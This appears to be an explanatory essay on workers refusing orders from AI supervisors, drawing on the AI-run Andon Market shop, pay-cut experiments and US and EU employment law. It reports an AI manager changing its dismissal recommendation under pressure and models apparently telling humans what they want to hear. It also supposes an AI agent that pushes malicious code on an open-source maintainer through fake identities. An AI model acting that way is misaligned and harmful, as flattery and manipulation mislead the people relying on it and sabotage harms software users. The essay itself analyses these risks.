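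The exchange also looks like an obedience experiment with the roles reversed. Luna first proposed the milder penalty, then changed its recommendation when a human pressed it. It may have been responding to new information, since the earlier conversations with the employee made dismissal more reasonable. But if software changes its recommendation so easily, a manager who already wants to dismiss someone could get it to recommend the dismissal and then tell the employee that the AI had decided.

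Andon Labs replayed the scenario with seven leading AI models. The lab said the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the leading question, the result may partly show that advanced models are better at working out what a human wants to hear.

### Ignoring Luna's instructions

The dismissed employee also ignored some of Luna's instructions, left the shop floor without permission and bought snacks with the company card, according to TechFeed. Nothing suggests that the employee objected to the instructions on moral grounds.

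The case shows that workers could disobey Luna for a long time without losing their jobs. Accounts differ on whether the lateness went on for weeks or months, and The Next Web reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training. In July, another employee who had promised to be only half an hour late opened the shop after 91 minutes, and Luna recorded "no issue".

A worker who quietly ignored a harmful order might therefore have got away with it. In terms of the four conditions, the refusal might have held because Luna forgot to enforce the order. But Luna's poor memory could also undo an open refusal. If a worker persuaded Luna that an instruction was unfair, Luna might forget the conversation and repeat the instruction a month later.

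AI supervisors may not stay this lenient. Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner, but he warns that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". Even without such training, AI managers with better memory would make it harder for workers to quietly refuse orders.

Workers' opinions of Luna are weak evidence of whether they would refuse its orders. One told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had and that Luna was "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others found working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". According to Mixnews, a co-worker of the dismissed employee said that he was there only because he needed a job. People can dislike having an AI boss and still do what it asks, particularly if they can't afford to leave.

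### What one publicised shop can show

Andon Market is good evidence that software can already hire people, set their hours and recommend dismissing them. It also showed that an AI manager can forget a policy it wrote weeks earlier. Short experiments in which the supervisor sends a single message would miss this weakness.

This case can't show how often workers refuse harmful orders. Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, and it is not known to have ordered any of them to harm someone. Even if all three had obeyed such an order, that would be weak evidence that workers rarely refuse. If half of all workers would refuse, three workers would still all obey one time in eight (0.5^3).

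There was also no similar shop with a human manager to compare it with. Petersson's claim that a human would have acted sooner is plausible, but he was comparing Luna with an imagined manager. It is equally unclear whether the staff would have ignored fewer instructions from a person.

The staff also had unusual protection. Andon Labs was watching Luna for mistakes to learn from, while an ordinary company might install an AI supervisor to save money and have nobody check its decisions. The lab could also tolerate losses. The shop's account fell from $100,000 to $61,000 in five months, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers. A business that had to make money might have put more pressure on its workers.

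Publicity is another problem. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs. That may be too harsh, since the failures are informative and the lab disclosed embarrassing ones. Still, most of what is known about Luna's decisions comes from Andon Labs, which built Luna and chose what to publish. Workers who knew reporters might visit may also have behaved differently from workers in an ordinary shop.

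The lab could learn more about refusal by having Luna give workers an improper instruction, such as to take shifts away from a colleague because she has a child. The lab would have to prevent the change from taking effect and tell the workers about the test afterwards. It would also need several similar shops, some with human managers, to show whether people refuse an AI more or less often than a human.

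### When a human boss passes on ChatGPT's decisions

In many offices, software may influence orders without giving them. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire* describes a manager at a legal technology start-up. According to a lawyer who worked there, he based structural decisions, including whom to hire and dismiss, solely on conversations with ChatGPT. He also told staff to discuss their ideas with the AI before meetings or before contacting him, and treated not doing so as a sign that they didn't care about their jobs.

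The manager had power over the staff here and ChatGPT had none, so ChatGPT was not an AI supervisor. His staff had the same reasons to obey him as they would any other human boss. Officers in the pay-cut experiments obeyed the human supervisor more than the AI. If a manager passed on the AI's figure as his own, officers would presumably respond as they did to the human, and Jamie would lose whatever protection people's reluctance to obey machines provides.

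The staff at the start-up eventually found out that the decisions came from ChatGPT, because shared accounts let them read the manager's conversations with it. It is hard to predict how knowing this affects obedience. People might take the orders less seriously, or they might assume the manager had checked the AI's reasoning and agreed with it. The pay-cut experiments did not include a human who openly relayed an AI's order.

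One advantage of relaying orders through a human manager is that he could notice ChatGPT had proposed something discriminatory and decide not to pass it on. But this helps only if he uses his own judgement, and the lawyer's account suggests he had largely stopped doing so.

The lawyer eventually quit over the company's heavy reliance on AI, including an AI-generated handbook that staff called "The Bible", rather than over an unethical order. Nothing in her account suggests that her departure changed how the company made decisions.

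Arguing with such a boss might not have worked either. Another worker interviewed for the article, at a non-profit organisation, said that her boss's reliance on AI stalled decisions about ideas the AI had not suggested. An officer who proposed cancelling Jamie's pay cut might likewise have to get the chatbot to recommend it before the manager would agree.

### People outside the chain of command

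AI agents can also pressure people who don't work for them. Maintainers of open-source software, for instance, decide which changes from outside contributors go into a program. An agent could submit malicious code and use several fake identities to urge a maintainer to accept it.

The maintainer is in some ways better placed to refuse than the HR officer. The agent needs his approval and can't cut his pay or fire him for refusing. His role also gives him a reason to look for problems, since it includes checking code from strangers, while the officer's role is to carry out decisions that the company has supposedly already checked.

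His main difficulty is recognizing that the code is harmful. Malicious code can look like a routine improvement, and praise from several apparent strangers might persuade him that others have examined it. The fake identities may also make refusal uncomfortable, because he would seem to be delaying a group of users.

If a maintainer rejects an AI agent's code, he protects everyone who uses that program, unless a second maintainer accepts the code. The agent can still submit similar code to another project. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging evidence that people can resist an AI agent, but it is little evidence of what an officer would do if his next evaluation depended on the agent.

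## What refusing costs a worker, and what the law protects

If an officer refuses to enter the pay cut for Jamie, the single parent in the pay-cut experiments, the company can punish the officer until he gives in or pass the task to a colleague. Either way, the refusal doesn't hold, so the fourth condition fails. The experiments ended before either could happen. Other evidence comes from how employers treat staff who overrule software and from the laws that limit that treatment.

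### Smaller bonuses for overruling an AI

Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam of the German business schools Frankfurt School and ESMT Berlin. Decision-makers received a recommendation from a computer model and either followed it or used their own judgement. Managers then set their bonuses. According to a press release on ResponseSource, some managers saw all the recommendations, while others saw only one or none.

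Managers paid smaller bonuses to people who departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better result. Gaskell adds in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that managers were especially likely to penalize people when the decision turned out badly.

An invented example shows why this discourages even confident people. Suppose an officer gets a bonus of €1,000 for following the software, €900 for overruling it and being right, and €500 for overruling it and being wrong. If he is 80% sure he is right, he can expect €820 from overruling it (0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 500), which is €180 less than he would get for following it, and even if he is certain, he loses €100.

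An officer who spares Jamie would probably do worse. In the experiment, a good decision at least produced a good result that the manager could see. In a company that is trying to save money on salaries, the officer's refusal looks like a failure, even if it is right, because any money left in Jamie's pay counts against the savings.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about unethical orders, because the managers were human, the AI gave advice rather than orders, and nobody asked the decision-makers to harm anyone. The penalties may also have been small, since the press release gives no amounts. But the experiment shows how penalties can turn an AI's advice into an order even if nobody calls it one.

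A company could instead reward people for catching the software's mistakes. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people tended to accept AI recommendations when they had no suitable incentive to check them. Bonuses linked to the AI's confidence reduced this overreliance and improved decisions, but they could also make people rely on the AI less when its judgment was better than theirs.

Such bonuses work best where the company later learns which decisions were correct. A lender eventually finds out who repaid a loan, but nobody finds out how large Jamie's pay cut should have been. The software could also predict with high confidence, and even correctly, that she will take more sick days than her colleagues. The officer objects that she shouldn't lose money for it, and a bonus for accuracy doesn't reward him for saying so.

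### A score that ignored the reason for an absence

A scoring system can penalize people for refusing even if nobody decides to punish them. On 31 December 2020, a labour court in Bologna ruled on a case that three Italian unions had brought against the food delivery company Deliveroo. The dispute was about how riders booked their shifts, which worked roughly like this:

1. Each rider had a reliability score, which fell when the rider missed a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours in advance. A second score measured how often the rider worked at busy weekend times.
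2. Riders with the best scores could book the following week's shifts from 11 a.m. on Monday. The others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when fewer good shifts were left.
3. A rider whose score fell therefore had less choice of work, and could easily earn less.

The system took no account of why a rider had missed a shift. Someone who overslept lost as much standing as someone who was ill, looking after a sick child or on strike. The court held that treating these absences alike was indirect discrimination, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule put some people at a particular disadvantage. It noted that Deliveroo made exceptions for a few things, such as technical faults, so the company could have considered other reasons too.

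The unions had to present facts that suggested discrimination, but they did not have to find a rider who had lost work because of a strike. Deliveroo then had to disprove the discrimination, which was difficult because it had not shown the court in detail how the ranking worked. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling.

Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system by then. In July 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the company €2.5 million over its handling of riders' data, partly because it had not been open enough about its algorithms.

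A striker could have kept his score by cancelling a day early, but another rider could then have taken the shift, and the strike would have cost Deliveroo little. His refusal failed the fourth condition either way, because he could avoid the penalty only by making himself easy to replace.

These riders were defending their own interests, not refusing to harm someone else. But an officer could face the same problem if his rating falls with every unfinished task and the software cannot record his objection. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that some app-based gig workers said ratings, bonuses and similar pressures had led them to accept unsafe work.

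### Backing from higher management

Someone higher in the company can cancel a penalty that a supervisor imposes. Spector's *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions* summarises a study in which he and four colleagues collected 110 incidents from workers whose supervisors had asked them to do something unethical. The requests included forging patient records to inflate an insurance bill and charging customers for things they had not received.

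Roughly a third of the employees complied, a third refused and a third complied partially. One teacher, told to pass a student so that he could play sports, offered to let him make up the missing work instead. Employees weighed the risk that their supervisor would punish them for refusing against the risk that higher management would find out and dismiss them for complying. When they knew that higher management would support them, they felt able to refuse.

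This is plausible, but the study can't show how much difference the support made, because Spector and his colleagues looked for themes in what people wrote and did not test whether support caused more refusals. People may also remember their refusals more easily than their compliance, or prefer to report them. Even with a random sample of 110, the share who refused in the wider population could be from about a quarter to two fifths.

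All these supervisors were human. An officer who works for software may find it harder to tell who would back him, especially if the directors bought the software because they trust its judgement. In the bonus experiment, the human managers sided with the AI. A company that wanted refusals to work as a safeguard would have to name a person who can settle disputed orders, and stop the software from scoring the officer on an order while that person reviews the dispute.

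Researchers could test this by repeating the pay-cut experiment and telling half of the officers that the head of HR will protect anyone who refuses an instruction in good faith. If many more officers in that half than in the other didn't cut Jamie's pay, fear of a bad evaluation would explain much of the obedience in the original experiment.

### Whether the pay cut is illegal

Most laws that protect workers who refuse an order apply only if the order is illegal or the worker reasonably believes it is. Whether cutting Jamie's pay is illegal or only unethical depends on where she works.

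Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, covers sex, race, colour, religion and national origin, but not parenthood. The cut would be illegal if the company imposed it on single mothers but not single fathers. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not refuse to hire women with small children while hiring men who had them.

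If the software treats single mothers and fathers alike, Jamie could argue that the policy mostly hurts women, since most single parents are women. She would need evidence about other people's pay, because one pay cut does not show a pattern. The company could reply that it has a legitimate business reason.

Some states protect more people. New York bans employment discrimination based on familial status, which includes having a child at home. California bans discrimination based on marital status, so Jamie could argue that the software would not have changed her pay if she were married. Texas law on private employers covers neither status.

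EU law also forbids sex discrimination in pay, including policies that put women at a particular disadvantage without a good reason. Some member states go further. France, for example, bans discrimination based on family situation. In much of Europe an employer needs an employee's agreement to reduce a salary fixed in her contract, so the cut could be illegal whatever the reason.

The order is therefore very likely illegal in New York and France and probably illegal in California, while in Texas it may be legal, though still unethical. An officer can't be expected to work this out in the minute it takes to enter a figure, and it's even harder if his screen shows only a score.

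### Refusing an illegal order in the United States

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Many states make an exception for people who refuse to break the law. Texas created its exception in *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985).

Michael Hauck, a deckhand, was ordered to pump his boat's bilges into the water. He had seen a notice on the boat saying that this was illegal, and he phoned the Coast Guard, which confirmed it. He refused and lost his job. His employer claimed it fired him for other failings, such as refusing to swab the deck. The Texas Supreme Court decided that a worker could sue over being fired for refusing to commit an illegal act, but only if the refusal was the sole reason for the firing. It also limited this protection to laws that carry criminal penalties.

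That would probably not help the officer. Discrimination in pay can lead to a lawsuit, but it is not normally a crime. The exception also covers only dismissal, so the company could still lower his rating or deny him a raise. Software that logs every late arrival and missed target would make it easier for the company to cite another reason for dismissing him.

Other American laws give him a better chance:

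| Law | Who is covered | Which orders | What the worker must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sabine Pilot* (Texas) | Employees in Texas | Acts that carry criminal penalties | Refusing was the only reason for the dismissal |
| Title VII (federal) | Staff of employers with at least 15 employees | Orders the worker reasonably believes to be discrimination under Title VII | The employer would not have punished the worker without the refusal |
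| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Employees in California | Acts that would break a federal, state or local law or regulation | Refusing contributed to the punishment; the employer must then show clearly that it would have done the same anyway |
| AB 701 (California) | Hourly warehouse staff of large employers | Quotas that leave no time for breaks, the toilet or safety rules | The quota had this effect, or the employer had not disclosed it |

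Title VII protects people who oppose discrimination. The federal agency that enforces it said in 2016 guidance that refusing an order counts as opposition if the worker reasonably believes the order is discriminatory. The officer doesn't have to be right about the law, but he should say he thinks the cut discriminates against women. Objecting that the cut is unfair to parents might not be enough.

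California's discrimination law works similarly, and the state's Supreme Court has considered a case very like the officer's. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), a male executive told a regional manager, Elysa Yanowitz, to fire a saleswoman because he did not find her attractive enough. Yanowitz kept asking for a proper reason and did not carry out the order. She said the company then began looking for faults in her work.

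The court ruled that refusing such an order is protected if the employee reasonably believes it is discriminatory and the employer knows she believes this, even if she never says so outright. But she was given the order in 1997, and the 2005 ruling only allowed her claim to continue. The chance of winning a case eight years later may not reassure an officer who has a mortgage to pay.

These rules also assume that somebody knew about the refusal and punished it. Suppose CompNet, the AI supervisor, automatically lowers the officer's rating for missing a savings target, and a director dismisses everyone with a low rating. The director may never have heard of Jamie. It is unclear whether a court would see the officer's dismissal as punishment for opposing discrimination or as the ordinary result of a missed target. The officer would have a stronger case if he had sent his objection to a human,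 because the company could then hardly claim not to have known about it.

California's AB 701 comes closest to a right to disobey an algorithm, because warehouse quotas often come from software that tracks how fast people work. It applies to employers with at least 100 staff at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. According to a California Senate committee analysis, these employers may not punish workers for missing a quota that keeps them from using the toilet or following health and safety laws. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer disproves it.

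The law lists what a warehouse quota may not prevent, such as taking a break, and anyone can check whether there was time for one. The worker therefore does not have to persuade anyone that the quota is unethical. But the law covers only orders that harm the workers who receive them, so it does not protect an HR officer who refuses to harm somebody else.

### California's law on dismissal by software

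On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The California Senate's pre-signing press release, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must check the result against other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use the result if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The dismissal at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop with an AI manager, might have met this standard, since staff at the lab reviewed it.

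The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example that resembles Jamie's situation. Software flags an employee for chronic absenteeism based on her timecards. A human then finds in the file that she was on protected leave, so the employer may not use the software's finding to discipline or dismiss her.

This makes the reviewer's rejection hard to bypass, at least on paper. But the reviewer can reject a result only for being wrong, not for being unfair. If the software correctly reported that a parent had taken more unprotected days off than her colleagues, a reviewer who thought dismissing her was cruel could not use this law to block the decision. An employer could also choose a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the software.

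The law forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it, report a violation or help to enforce it "in any manner". It does not specifically mention protection for the reviewer, but a reviewer who refused to approve an unsupported dismissal could argue that he was helping to enforce the law. No court has ruled on this argument because the law is not yet in effect.

Jamie's pay cut is probably outside the rule on human review, because the company is saving money rather than disciplining her. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have come closer to covering it. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the bill defined employment-related decisions to include wages, work schedules and evaluations. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that the bill would also have covered independent contractors.

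Another part of SB 947 could still help her. It bars employers from using automated systems in any kind of decision to break civil rights laws or to infer a protected characteristic. If cutting her pay for being a single parent is discrimination based on marital status, using CompNet to do it also violates SB 947. If CompNet inferred from her address or insurance that she was single, that alone would be a violation.

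Enforcement may be weak. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than an eighth of the $4,151 that CompNet wanted to take from Jamie. The labour commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek court orders and punitive damages. Earlier versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would have let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that provision. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) lists only the commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors as enforcers. If one of them sues over the human-review rules and shows that the employer used software for the decision, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the software.

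### Overriding software in Europe

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) gives the most direct protection to people who overrule software. Article 10 requires digital labour platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These overseers must have the training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this job. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

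An overseer doesn't have to show that the decision he overrode was illegal, which makes Article 10 much broader than the American rules. He would still have to show that he was dismissed because of the override, and national law determines how. The Directive makes this easier for the platform workers themselves. If they present facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform has to prove that it had another reason.

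But few people are in the overseer's position. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* lists four criteria for a platform: it provides a service at least partly online, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work to provide it, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. These criteria cover food delivery, ride-hailing and some freelance websites. An ordinary company that uses CompNet in its personnel department is not a platform. Even at a platform, a payroll clerk who refuses to enter a figure might not count as an overseer unless the company has given him that role.

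Most workers can't rely on the Directive yet either, because each member state has to write it into national law first. The deadline was 2 December 2026. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had introduced parts of the Directive. According to Human Rights Watch, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

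An overseer at a private platform in Germany generally can't sue his employer under the Directive itself, because EU directives don't directly bind private companies. The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in writing a directive into national law, but that does not get a fired overseer his job back. Human Rights Watch notes that the EU's top court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with another directive, on whistleblowers.

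Laws that are passed late may also be weak. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, who sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the Directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protection for other workers.

Dismissal protection also does little for people whom the law treats as self-employed. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the Directive presumes a worker to be an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A worker recognised as an employee gains the ordinary employment rights of their country, which may include protection against unfair dismissal.

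The EU's AI Act, which applies to ordinary companies, classes AI systems as high-risk if they make decisions about the terms of someone's job, promotion or dismissal. This would presumably include CompNet. Employers must assign human oversight of such systems to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The systems must be designed so that these people can disregard or reverse a result.

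Unlike Article 10, the AI Act does not forbid the employer to dismiss an overseer for using this authority. It places duties on the companies that build and use the system, and public authorities enforce them. An officer who lost his job after overriding CompNet would have to rely on his country's employment law. The Act's duties have also not begun, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems.

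### Reporting the order

An officer who is afraid to refuse an order might still report it, and in some respects the law protects reporting better than refusing. The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work and report it inside the company or to an authority, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe the report is true. If they then suffer a disadvantage, the employer has to prove that the disadvantage was unrelated to the report.

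The protection covers only certain subjects, such as product safety, financial services and the environment, although member states can add others. The EU's list includes personal data but not discrimination at work. The officer might therefore be safer reporting that CompNet had misused data about Jamie's family than reporting that it had discriminated against her.

The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But its oversight duties don't apply to companies until December 2027, so a company can't breach them before then.

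Reporting an order does not give the officer a right to disobey it. If he reports the pay cut and also refuses to enter it, the company might punish him for refusing and claim that the punishment had nothing to do with the report. California avoids this problem because section 1102.5 protects both employees who report a violation and those who refuse to take part in one.

### Refusing an order and contesting a decision

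Several of these laws help Jamie challenge the decision rather than help the officer refuse it. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* lists the rights the Platform Work Directive gives people affected by automated decisions, including the right to have a human review significant decisions and the right to contest them. If Jamie worked for a platform, she could ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform would have to answer, normally within two weeks.

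A right to review works even where the software changes salaries by itself, with no officer who could refuse. The company also can't get round it by finding a more obedient officer. But Jamie can't complain until she knows something is wrong, and she may see only that her pay has fallen by $4,000, not that her colleagues lost $1,000. Even if she complains, she may miss a rent payment before anyone answers.

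The officer's refusal comes before the employee loses any money, and she doesn't need to know about it. He may also be the only person who has seen both the order and the reason for it. But laws against retaliation protect his job without protecting her salary. If the company keeps him on and leaves his rating alone, it can ask the next officer to enter the cut without retaliating against him under Title VII or section 1102.5.

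The Platform Work Directive goes further. If overseers find that a system carries a high risk of discrimination, or that its decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or dropping it. One overseer's objection could then protect every worker the software manages, and the platform could not lawfully avoid it by passing the order to a colleague.
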